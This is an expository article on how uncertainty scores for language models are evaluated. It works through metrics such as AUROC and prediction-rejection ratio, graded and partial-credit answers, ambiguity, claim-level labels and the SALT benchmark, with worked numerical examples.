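# Graded, Multiple and Uncertain Answers in the Evaluation of Language Model Uncertainty

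## How uncertainty scores are tested and what a correct-or-wrong label assumes

Uncertainty quantification for language models means estimating how much to trust a given response. A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, and its false statements read as fluently as its true ones. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably fictional. The model named a book that does not seem to exist. When they asked about its confidence, it apologised and named a second book, which is real but by someone else.

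An uncertainty score is a number that a method assigns to a response or to the question that prompted it. The score should be higher when the response is less trustworthy, whereas a confidence score should be lower. A system can use a good score to decide when to decline to answer or hand the question to a person.

Researchers judge uncertainty methods mostly by whether their scores separate right answers from wrong ones. This test suits quiz questions with a single short answer. It works less well when an answer deserves partial credit, when several answers would do, when the question is ambiguous, or when nobody is sure the answer key is right. These cases cause problems for the methods as well as the grading, because many of the methods depend on there being one answer.

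### The standard test

*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) breaks the usual procedure into three steps. The model generates a response to each question, a correctness function marks each response, and a metric compares the marks with the uncertainty scores.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) quotes a question from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions: "Marie Curie's country of birth?" The reference answer is Poland. Suppose a model answers that she was born in Poland, and the method under test gives that answer an uncertainty score of 0.2. The answer matches the reference, so the researcher labels it 1, for correct. If the model had said France, the label would be 0. The researcher repeats this over hundreds or thousands of questions to get a score and a label for each answer.

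A person, a string-matching program or a second language model acting as judge can compare an answer with the reference. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about their uncertainty, instructs its judge to mark an answer correct if it is a valid answer to the question and means the same as the reference. Extra or missing detail does not count against an answer that still addresses the question. Some comparisons produce a grade, which a threshold then turns into a correct-or-wrong label. Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC, one of the standard metrics, accepts only these two labels.

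### Where the scores come from

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, put the main kinds of method into one software library to compare them on equal terms. The simplest method, sequence probability, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. This takes almost no computation beyond generating the response, but the result depends on wording, because "Poland" and "She was born in Poland" make the same claim and have different probabilities.

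Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, removes that dependence. The method samples several answers to the same question, puts two answers in the same group when each entails the other, adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy of these totals. The entropy is zero when every sample falls in one group, and it grows as the samples spread more evenly over more groups.

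Consistency methods also sample several answers but need only the text, so they work on commercial models that do not expose their probabilities. They compare the answers in pairs and combine the similarities into a single number. The crudest version counts how many different meanings the answers contain.

Researchers can also question the model directly. They can ask for its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "likely". Or they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability that the model replies "True". This second method is called P(True).

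Unlike sequence probability and P(True), semantic entropy describes the whole spread of answers to a question, so every response to that question gets the same value in the test, whether right or wrong.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose five responses have the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the ones at 0.5 and 0.9 are wrong. The wrong response has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right response, all except 0.5 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score gives 0.5, but lower values do occur. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, converted GPT-4o's verbal hedges into numbers with a table of human ratings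 and got an AUROC below 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from what a cautious system would do, which is to throw out the most uncertain response, then the next most uncertain, and so on. What counts is the average quality of the responses that remain. In the example 60% are right at the start. The share rises to 75% after the first rejection, slips to 67% because the response at 0.6 was a right one, and then reaches 100%. Over zero to four rejections the mean is 0.803. A perfect ordering would have given 0.870, and random rejection 0.600. PRR expresses the first figure as a fraction of the possible gain:

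PRR = (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600) ≈ 0.75

Random rejection therefore scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. Published versions use the area under all or most of the rejection curve. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) stops at 75% rejected, since nobody would run a system that rejects everything. Because PRR is based on averages, it can also be computed from grades instead of correct-or-wrong labels.

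AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, while calibration concerns their values. If a method is well calibrated, 80% of the responses to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error sorts responses into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and observed accuracy. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that a method can have zero calibration error without ranking the responses, by giving each one a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. In the example above, all five responses would get 60%, and the AUROC would be 0.5. A method can also rank responses well but be poorly calibrated. Raw entropies are not probabilities, so they need rescaling on held-out data before a calibration test makes sense.

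Most papers still test uncertainty scores against correctness. Liang and colleagues count 146 that do so among the 159 papers in their survey, and 81 of those report only ranking metrics. Three papers test whether a score can identify questions that are ambiguous, unanswerable or unlike anything in the training data. The count of 146 somewhat overstates the use of binary labels, since a few of those papers predict a graded measure of factual accuracy and the ranking metrics include PRR, which doesn't require a binary label. Duan and colleagues also describe correctness prediction, with metrics such as AUROC, as the usual way to evaluate uncertainty scores.

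### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A correctness label also does not record why a model was uncertain. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data and would remain even with more knowledge of the facts, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate the first with a coin toss and tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training data can settle. Their example of the second is the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini answered 6, but the digit is 5, and a model with better information would get it right.

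In the classical treatment, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total uncertainty. Both are defined over many versions of the model, all compatible with the training data. The aleatoric part is the entropy of the answers within each version, averaged over the versions. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of version, which is large when the versions have very different answer distributions. Liang and colleagues explain that this calculation is mostly impractical for a large language model because it needs a probability distribution over an enormous number of parameters.

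The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what one holds fixed. Two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is available, and uncertainty that looked aleatoric turns out to be epistemic. In language, a question can have several valid answers without being noisy in the way a coin toss is, and an ambiguous question becomes clear once the user explains it. Goloburda and colleagues therefore prefer to separate gaps in the model's knowledge, variety among valid outputs, and ambiguity in the input. The last two are aleatoric in the looser sense common in work on language models, because more than one answer could be acceptable even if the model had learned every relevant fact.

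### Four assumptions in the label

A correct-or-wrong label assumes that an answer is wholly right or wholly wrong. Suppose a model answers "What should I do about a nosebleed?" with "Pinch your nose and tilt your head back." The first half is standard first aid, but the second contradicts the usual advice to lean forward. Neither a label of 1 (correct) nor a label of 0 (wrong) shows that the reply mixes good and bad advice. The judge's rule in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* counts incomplete answers as correct if they still answer the question. This is a reasonable way to force a decision, but it gives an incomplete answer the same label as a full one.

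The label also assumes that each question has only one right answer, but "Can you name an animal that lives in the desert?" has dozens. If the only reference answer is "camel", "scorpion" scores 0. Adding more reference answers fixes this problem but doesn't change the uncertainty score.

The third assumption is that the question has one reading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers, depending on whether the person asking means a word game or a reading difficulty. Ambiguous questions also appear in benchmarks that weren't designed to include them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous. The square-root question is slightly ambiguous too, because the root rounded to seven places is 1.4142136, which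 ends in the model's answer, 6.

Finally, a correct-or-wrong label assumes that someone knows the reference answer is true. The evidence conflicts for "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", which comes from a small dataset of yes/no questions drawn from fact-checking sources. The collapse of Roman institutions supports yes, while the intellectual achievements of the Islamic world and the Carolingian court support no. The dataset lists both answers. A benchmark that kept only one would mark the other as wrong, even though it is defensible.

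### Disagreement and ignorance

These assumptions affect what the uncertainty scores mean as well as how answers are marked, so a better answer key would not be enough. Semantic entropy and the consistency methods treat disagreement among sampled answers as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Goloburda and colleagues explain that this inference is fair when the question is clear and has a single right answer, because a model with the knowledge gives that answer repeatedly, while a model without it produces varied guesses.

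Semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is right. Suppose a model answers the Marie Curie question ten times, with eight answers meaning Poland and two meaning France. If we treat the counts as probabilities and use natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is 0.50. Now suppose it answers the desert question ten times and names the camel, the scorpion, the fennec fox, the rattlesnake and the jerboa twice each. All ten answers are right, but the entropy is 1.61, more than three times as high. In an AUROC test, each of those answers is a right response with a high uncertainty score, so it counts against the method even if the answer key is perfect. Five different wrong guesses at Curie's birthplace, made twice each, would give the same entropy. Sequence probability has a related weakness, because when many answers are valid, each gets a smaller share of the probability.

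Agreement among sampled answers can also mislead. A model often settles on one reading of an ambiguous question and repeats it, and Goloburda and colleagues found lower uncertainty scores on such questions than on questions the model simply got wrong. Liang and colleagues show a small model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result. The mathematics case breaks none of the four assumptions, and changing the label would not fix it, because the problem lies in treating consistency as a sign of certainty.

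*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal proof of the dependence. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues summarise it, scores from consistency, or from comparing an ensemble of several models, are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Tomov and colleagues also report close-to-random performance on ambiguous data, which the lack of a guarantee would not by itself imply. Goloburda and colleagues found better results. All 16 of their methods had a lower average PRR across five models on questions with several valid answers than on questions with one, but the lower averages were still between 0.26 and 0.43, well above the zero of random rejection. Part of the difference between the two papers may arise because Goloburda and colleagues tested against correctness labels, while the proof concerns epistemic uncertainty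 itself.

In those experiments, the method that asks the model for its confidence had the largest average drop, from 0.61 to 0.26, so the problem is not confined to methods that compare samples. The drop varied widely between models, with GPT-4.1 losing little and Llama-3.3-70B falling sharply. This method can also assume that every answer is either right or wrong. The prompt in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the probability that the model's answer would be wrong, which doesn't account for an answer that is half right.

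## Giving an answer a grade instead of a right-or-wrong mark

A quality score rates a response with a number, usually between 0 and 1, whereas a correctness label marks it only as right or wrong. The half-right nosebleed advice might score 0.5. These scores come from very different procedures, so 0.5 can mean that half of the answer is true, that all of it is true but vague, or that the grader could not decide.

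### Where quality scores come from

| Source of the score | What goes in | What comes out | What 0.5 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | The response and a reference answer | Shared wording, or closeness between two numerical representations of meaning | Half the wording overlaps, or the texts are moderately close on a scale with no natural midpoint |
| Learned translation metric | The original sentence, its translation and usually a reference translation | A prediction of how people would rate the translation | A middling predicted rating |
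| Rubric grade from a person or a model | The question, the response and grading instructions | A grade, for example from 0 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Whatever the instructions describe at the middle of the scale |
| Average of several judges | Several marks for the same response | Their mean | Every judge found the response half good, or half of them accepted it and half rejected it |
| Unit tests | A program and a set of tests | The share of tests that the program passes | The program passes half of these particular tests |
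| Support for claims | A long response and a source of evidence | The share of claims that the evidence supports | The evidence supports half of the claims |

Word overlap takes the least computation of these scores. ROUGE-L, a common version, finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference share in the same order. Precision is the share of the response's words in that sequence, recall is the share of the reference's words, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. If the reference is "Poland" and the response is "She was born in Poland", precision is 1/5, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.33. If the reference is "She was born in Poland" and the response is "She was born in France", the F1 score is 0.80, so the wrong answer gets more than twice the grade of the right one.

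*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found the same sensitivity to length in real data. Among responses whose correctness all the human annotators agreed on, the ROUGE-L F1 score still favoured the shorter ones. Recall alone does not penalise length, but a model can exploit it by listing several wrong answers next to the right one. The paper also compared automatic scores with human marks for 450 responses, and the closest were those from language model judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text agrees with another.

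Other similarity scores use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and then compare the lists. The values of these scores have no obvious interpretation. In the papers that Santilli and colleagues reviewed, researchers counted a response as correct if it scored above 0.3 on one word-overlap measure, above 0.5 on ROUGE-L or above 0.9 on a neural-network measure. A response that scored 0.6 on all three would count as correct on the first two but not on the third.

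Translation needs a better measure than word overlap because a sentence usually has many good translations with few words in common. Developers of metrics such as COMET therefore train a network on human ratings of translations to predict the rating of a new one. The result is a position on a rating scale rather than a share, and some versions of COMET produce values below 0 or above 1. A clumsy but accurate translation and a fluent one that drops a "not" could plausibly get the same middling value.

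A rubric makes the grading criteria more explicit. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade long answers from 0 to 5, then rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They used whole grades because people judge more accurately on a scale with a few steps. On ASQA, a set of long-answer questions, GPT-4's grades correlated with human judgments at 76.2%, against 47.8% for the dataset's own automatic metric, though on one of their four datasets the dataset's metric did better. Graders of long answers also consider clarity and completeness as well as truth, so a rambling but accurate answer can get the same grade as a clear one that contains an error.

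Averaging over judges makes 0.5 possible again, but the average doesn't show whether the judges agreed. Two judges who both give 0.5 produce the same mean as one who gives 0 and one who gives 1.

A single unit test is more objective, but the share of tests passed depends heavily on which tests someone wrote. For example, a function that should report whether a number is even, but always answers "yes", passes half the tests if half of them use even numbers, although it is useless. A program whose only error is a misspelled variable name may crash every time and score 0.

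### Three meanings of 0.5

Whether 0.5 is a good confidence to report depends on why the grade is 0.5.

A grade of 0.5 can mean that the grader is unsure whether a response is right. For example, the reference answer might be "John Smith" and the response "J. Smith", with the grader putting even odds on these being the same person. The response is either right or wrong, and the 0.5 expresses only the grader's uncertainty. If the grader's odds are accurate, about 50 of 100 such responses will be right, so a model that reports a confidence of 0.5 for each is well calibrated. A model that knew which Smith it meant could do better by giving higher confidence to the right responses and lower confidence to the wrong ones.

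Suppose a model gives 100 replies like the nosebleed advice, each half right and half wrong. Its confidence in each should be 0 if confidence means the probability that the reply is completely right, and 1 if it means the probability that at least half the reply is right. A confidence of 0.5 fits only as a forecast of the grade, and a model that reports it in that sense is not unsure, because it has predicted its grade exactly. Huang and colleagues point out that a single confidence score for a long answer could mean either that the model is x% sure the answer is fully correct or that it is fully sure the answer is x% correct.

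Imprecise answers raise a different problem. Suppose the question is "Where was Marie Curie born?", the reference is "Warsaw", and the model answers "Poland". A grader might give 0.5 because "Poland" is less useful than "Warsaw". But "Poland" is still true, and a model that has learned this fact should report a confidence close to 1. A test that used 0.5 as the target confidence would reward the model for reporting too little confidence in a true answer.

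Huang and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by asking for a probability for every grade. A model that rates an answer as mediocre might put 50% on a grade of 2 out of 5 and 50% on a grade of 3. If it rates the answer as either excellent or worthless, it might instead put 50% on 0 and 50% on 5. Both distributions average 2.5 out of 5, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a single score would not distinguish them. The judges' grades can also be represented as a distribution, which preserves disagreement that a mean would hide.

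They tried two ways of getting these distributions. In one, the model repeatedly grades its own answer without seeing a reference. In the other, the model writes more answers to the same question, and the distribution comes from how similar these are to the original. They measured error as the gap between the probability given to each grade and how often that grade occurred. Averaged over five models, comparing answers worked better on ASQA, with an error of 18.3% against 29.0% for self-grading. On news summaries, self-grading worked better, with an error of 15.2% against 64.5%. A distribution removes the ambiguity in what the model is reporting, but the reported probabilities can still be badly wrong. Researchers have also not settled how to score these distributions. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) lists better calibration measures for continuous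 outcomes as future work.

### Right answers at different levels of precision

The question "When was Barack Obama born?" can be answered correctly with "August 4, 1961", "1961" or "the 20th century", though the last is barely informative. Most benchmarks keep reference answers at one level of precision, usually the finest, and mark anything coarser as wrong. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes GRANOLA QA, an evaluation that accepts answers at several levels of precision and records which level a response reaches.

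Each question has a list of reference answers ordered from fine to coarse. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. The evaluator looks for the finest entry that the response matches. Accuracy is 1 if the response matches any entry and 0 otherwise. A second score, informativeness, depends on the position *i* of the matching entry:

informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1))

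A response that matches nothing gets 0. The constant λ sets how quickly the credit falls. If λ is 0.69, credit halves at each step, so Westcliff-on-Sea gets 1, Essex 0.5 and England 0.25. "Essex" has an accuracy of 1 and an informativeness of 0.5. Together, these scores show that the answer is true but imprecise, which a single grade of 0.5 would not show. Choosing λ requires judging how useful a coarse answer is, and different users could reasonably choose different values.

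Yona and colleagues built their dataset from EntityQuestions, a collection of simple questions about people, places and works. They looked up short descriptions in the Wikidata knowledge base and had Google's PaLM 2-L model use them to write coarser answers. The dataset has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. They checked 124 questions by hand and found no false answers, but 6% of those questions had an answer too vague to be informative, and 9% had answers in the wrong order, such as "a public university" ahead of "a public university in Utah".

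Accepting coarser answers made only a modest difference. When PaLM 2-L answered in the usual way, 49.5% of its responses matched the original reference and another 5.6% matched only a coarser one. The models tended to give specific answers even when the details were wrong. When asked for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, ChatGPT gave the right year but the wrong day each time, answering "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958" on different attempts.

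Yona and colleagues therefore also changed how the model answers. Their method, DRAG, samples several responses and then has a model write the most specific answer consistent with all of them, which in the Bils case is "1958". This widened the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy at any level to nearly 20 points. For PaLM 2-M, the smaller model, ordinary decoding answered 50% of the questions wrongly. DRAG and the prompts that let the model say "I don't know" both reduced errors to between 35% and 37%. The prompts left up to 20% of questions unanswered, while DRAG left 7% unanswered and gave correct but coarse answers to about 20%.

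Some of this gain may come from guessing rather than knowledge. A model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, but guessing the right town is much harder.

The Bils example also shows that an uncertainty score applies to answers at a particular level of precision. The three samples give three different dates, so their semantic entropy is 1.10. Grouped by year, they all agree and the entropy is 0. A value of 1.10 is appropriate for a response that gives a full date but too high for one that says "1958". If a researcher used it for "1958" anyway, the correct answer would count against the method, as the desert animals did. Yona and colleagues tested answers, not uncertainty scores, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

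An ordinary similarity score is a poor substitute for the list of coarser answers. Yona and colleagues applied BLEURT, a learned similarity metric, to responses from PaLM 2-L. Responses that matched the original reference averaged 0.83, while correct but coarse ones averaged 0.28, almost the same as wrong ones, at 0.26. A similarity score for "London" and "Battersea" does not account for the fact that Battersea is in London.

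GRANOLA QA matches responses to entries in the list by word overlap. In one of the published examples, "London" matches "London Borough of Sutton" with an overlap of 0.40. The wrong date "March 22, 1958" would have an overlap of 0.50 with "1958", so any threshold low enough to accept "London" would also accept the date. The published dataset contains no questions about dates, so this error doesn't affect its results, but anyone extending the method to dates would need a stricter way of matching.

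### Grades that have an order

School grades go up in steps. If an expert gives a student's answer 3 points out of 3, a program that gives it 2 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives it 0. If we check only whether the program's grade matches the expert's, both mistakes count the same.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) compared 14 uncertainty methods on automatic grading in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*. They used 14 language models and 14 questions in subjects from essay writing to chemistry, with scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Each model graded each student answer five times. Some methods computed uncertainty from the spread of the five grades, and others compared the written reasons that came with them. Here the model's response is itself a grade, and its quality depends on how close it is to the expert's grade.

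For AUROC and the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of responses rejected (AUARC), Li and colleagues counted any grade that differed from the expert's as wrong. For the C-index and AUERC, they used the size of the error. The C-index compares pairs of responses and measures how often the one with the larger error also has the higher uncertainty. AUERC tracks the average size of the remaining errors as the most uncertain responses are rejected, so lower values are better.

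Suppose three grades are off by 0, 1 and 3 points and have uncertainty scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. Both wrong grades have higher uncertainty than the correct one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. The C-index also compares the two wrong grades with each other, and this pair is in the wrong order because the smaller error has the higher uncertainty. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the C-index is 0.67.

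The benchmark is somewhat inconsistent about whether distances between grades are meaningful. Li and colleagues argue in their introduction that the steps between grades are not comparable and that taking differences between them is invalid, yet AUERC averages these differences. The C-index avoids averaging, but it still has to treat mistaking a 3 for a 2 as equal to mistaking a 1 for a 0. One of their datasets shows why this is doubtful. It uses 3 for a fully correct answer, 2 for a partly correct one, 1 for one that contradicts the reference and 0 for an irrelevant one. Mistaking a correct answer for a partly correct one counts as a one-point error, and so does mistaking a partly correct answer for a contradictory one, although the second mistake seems more serious. The order of the grades is enough to establish that 3 is further from 0 than from 2, but comparing errors that start at different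 grades requires an assumption about the size of the steps.

In this benchmark, the entropy of the five grades had the best average rank on all four measures, including 4.71 for AUROC and 5.44 for the C-index, where a lower rank is better. The share of samples that disagreed with the most common grade was a close second, at 4.82 and 5.50. The gaps were smaller on the C-index, which takes the size of errors into account. Average word overlap among the written reasons, the best of the methods that used those reasons, went from 6.97 on AUROC to 6.69 on the C-index. Average ranks do not show how large the differences in performance were, and in a case study of the strongest grader, Gemini 3 Flash, the methods based on written reasons performed best.

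None of the 14 methods accounts for how far apart the grades are. Five grades of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 have an entropy of 0.67, and so do 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0, even though the disagreement in the second set is much larger. Standard deviation separates the two sets, at 0.49 and 1.47, but it relies on the same assumption about equal steps. The benchmark compares methods that ignore distance using measures that reward accounting for it, and doesn't show whether a method that used distance would do better.

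### A biography with ten claims

Partial credit is hardest to avoid in long answers, which almost always mix true and false statements. Suppose a model writes a biography of Marie Curie with ten claims. A reliable source supports seven of them: she was born in Warsaw, was born in 1867, studied at the Sorbonne, married Pierre Curie, discovered polonium, discovered radium, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. The model gets the other three wrong. It dates her Nobel Prize in Chemistry to 1910 instead of 1911, gives her three daughters instead of two, and dates her death to 1936 instead of 1934.

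A threshold on the whole answer reduces this mixture to one label. With a threshold of 0.5, the biography counts as correct, and the label doesn't show that three of its statements are false. With a threshold of 0.8, it gets the same "incorrect" label as a biography in which every claim is false.

The share of supported claims, 0.7, at least separates those two biographies, but it does not show which claims are wrong or how much they matter. If the biography changed her birthplace from Warsaw, which is correct, to Paris and corrected the number of daughters, it would still score 0.7, although many readers would think it was worse.

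The score also doesn't account for what the model left out. The biography doesn't mention that Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize or that she organised mobile X-ray units during the First World War. A one-sentence biography that says only that she was born in Warsaw would score a perfect 1. This share measures precision, and catching omissions requires recall. If an editor listed 14 facts that a good biography should contain, and the seven true claims were among them, recall would be 7/14, or 0.5. The one-sentence version would get 1/14 at most. However, someone has to write that list, and editors may disagree about what belongs in it.

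The score also depends on how the text is divided into claims. "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" can count as one false claim, or as a true claim about the prize and a false one about the year. Splitting it raises the biography's score from 7/10 to 8/11, or 0.73. The number of claims also matters when scores are combined across answers. Averaging the biography's original 7/10 with the one-sentence version's 1/1 gives 0.85, but pooling their claims gives 8 supported out of 11, or 0.73. Averaging gives each answer equal weight, while pooling gives more weight to answers with more claims.

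With ten separate labels, the researcher can test whether an uncertainty method identifies the false claims. *LitCab* (2023), a paper on calibration, does this for paragraphs. It breaks the text into claims, computes a confidence for each claim from the probabilities of the tokens that express it, and uses GPT-4 to decide whether passages retrieved from Wikipedia support the claim. A method that gave the three false claims about Curie higher uncertainty than the seven true ones would get an AUROC of 1. The researcher could not measure this with only the whole-answer label or the share of 0.7.

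Claim labels have weaknesses of their own. A true claim that the retrieved passages don't mention counts as unsupported, and mistakes in splitting or checking the text lead to errors in the labels. The labels also don't capture omissions, because a fact the model never mentioned has neither a label nor an uncertainty score. Errors also tend to occur together. If the model gets Curie's year of death wrong and then uses it to calculate her age at death, one mistake produces two false claims.

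Pooling claims from many answers can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a method gives an uncertainty score of 0.1 to every claim about Curie and 0.9 to every claim about an obscure chemist, whose ten-claim biography has only three supported claims. Pooling all 20 claims and counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.70. Within each biography the AUROC is 0.5, because every claim has the same score. The scores reflect that the chemist is harder to write about, but they would not help a reader find the false claims in either biography.

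### SALT and long answers with an exact key

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv avoid both the splitting and the judging by using SALT, their benchmark of generated tasks that each have one exact long answer. They argue that label errors seriously distort the results of this kind of test. They calculate that if 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect AUROC of 1 would appear as 0.90.

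The main results come from six tasks:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of another
- predicting the output of a Python function
- deducing which variables in a set of logical formulas are true or false
- replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner
- listing, in order, every word of a given kind in a passage

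Together these tasks have 1,748 problems, whose answers contain 54,797 elements, such as the entries of a matrix or the letters of a DNA sequence. More than half of the elements come from the DNA task, so Amit and colleagues compute results for each task separately before averaging them.

A program splits the model's answer at its commas or spaces and compares each element with the one in the same position in the answer key. Only an exact match counts, so if the key has 135, −135 is as wrong as 7. The scoring needs no judge, and the program can generate as many new problems as researchers need, so models won't have seen the answers in training.

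Matching by position can severely penalise a single omission. If the task is to list the colours in a passage and the key is "red blue red green", a model that misses the first word and writes "blue red green" gets nothing right, because each of its words is one place too early. Amit and colleagues also tried an alignment algorithm that permits gaps, which would credit all three words. It raised precision on all the tasks, most noticeably on the logic problems.

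They kept the stricter rule for their main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error. This argument is fair for matrices but weaker for lists of colours. They also give an example in which the key has five elements, the model produces two, and both match after alignment. They report that alignment lowers precision from 50% to 40% here, but the paper defines precision as the number of matches divided by the number of elements produced, so it would rise to 100%.

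The rule matters for uncertainty as well as accuracy. After one omission, a model may be confident and correct about the content of every later element, yet the labels mark them all as wrong. The labels have no noise in the sense that everyone applying the rule would get the same ones, but they may not identify the elements a user would want flagged.

Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, using uncertainty methods that either rely on token probabilities or prompt the model for its confidence. The probability methods did better on both ranking and calibration. But they mostly failed to locate errors within an answer, which claim-level labels are supposed to make possible. For many models, the AUROC for single elements within one answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. Ranking worked significantly better when the unit was a whole line, such as a row of a matrix. A line is wrong if any of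 its elements is wrong, so a method can succeed at this level without locating the error. Amit and colleagues do not claim to fully explain the gap, but they name the shifting of positions as one possible cause.

Models trained to reason step by step were much more accurate than otherwise identical models without that training, but their confidence separated right elements from wrong ones less well. The size of the decline is unclear because the paper's main text gives a fall in AUROC of 23.3%, while an appendix gives a median of about 5% for reasoning models and about 2% for ordinary models with a step-by-step prompt.

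Ten claim labels may not amount to ten separate pieces of evidence. On the DNA task, Amit and colleagues changed letters that a model had already written and then had it produce the next one. Adding errors to the earlier text lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, and correcting errors raised it by 12. The earlier mistakes should have made no difference, because each letter of the answer depends only on the matching letter in the question. In the biography, too, a false claim could make the next one less reliable even when the two have no logical connection.

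SALT gives up much realism to get exact labels. Its answers allow no paraphrase and no choice about what to include, and every element counts equally. The problem fixes the length of the answer, so a model can't improve its score by saying less. This is probably why precision and recall have an average correlation of 0.98 on SALT, whereas a short biography can easily have high precision and low recall. The prompt contains nearly all the information needed to answer, so most mistakes are slips in copying or calculation rather than factual errors about the world. Amit and colleagues also left out semantic entropy and other methods that compare several sampled answers.

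To see whether their findings carry over, they compared the probability methods' rankings on SALT with those on two established benchmarks. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the rank correlation reached 0.68 for AUROC when SALT's unit was the line. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, agreement was weak. Both benchmarks have short answers with a fixed key, so neither comparison shows whether the same methods would find the false claims in a biography.

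## Measuring an uncertainty score against graded quality

Once each response has a quality grade, researchers need to compare the grades with the uncertainty scores. They usually apply a threshold to the grades, which turns them into the right-or-wrong labels that AUROC needs. Other evaluations keep the grades and test either whether quality falls as uncertainty rises or whether a method's confidence predicts the grade itself.

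### How a threshold can pick the winner

Santilli and colleagues list the quality functions and thresholds in eight papers on uncertainty. Six of the eight used ROUGE-L, four with a threshold of 0.5 and two with a range of thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. The list includes the LM-Polygraph benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 on AlignScore, although its main metric, PRR, uses the grades directly. Vashurin and colleagues, who built the benchmark, criticize arbitrary thresholds for making results from different papers incomparable.

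A badly chosen threshold can make the labels nearly useless. When Santilli and colleagues compared thresholded scores with human judgments, some thresholds gave almost every response the same label, and agreement with the annotators fell sharply. The best threshold for the ROUGE-L F1 score varied between tasks and depended heavily on how wordy the responses were, so a threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. For AlignScore, ROUGE-L recall and language model judges, agreement depended much less on the threshold.

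Accurate grades don't solve the problem. Suppose six answers, A to F, have quality scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Method X ranks them A, B, C, F, E, D from most to least certain, and method Y ranks them C, B, A, D, E, F. X reverses the order of the three worst answers, and Y reverses the order of the three best.

| Threshold | Answers that count as right | AUROC of X | AUROC of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
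| 0.9 | A | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | A, B | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.60 | 1.00 |

X has the higher AUROC at a threshold of 0.7, the methods tie at 0.5, and Y has the higher AUROC at 0.3, although the answers, grades and uncertainty scores are the same each time. This happens because AUROC compares only answers on opposite sides of the threshold. At 0.7, D, E and F all count as wrong, so reversing them doesn't lower X's AUROC. At 0.3, A, B and C all count as right, so Y's mistakes in ordering them have no effect. Averaged over the five thresholds, both methods have an AUROC of 0.87.

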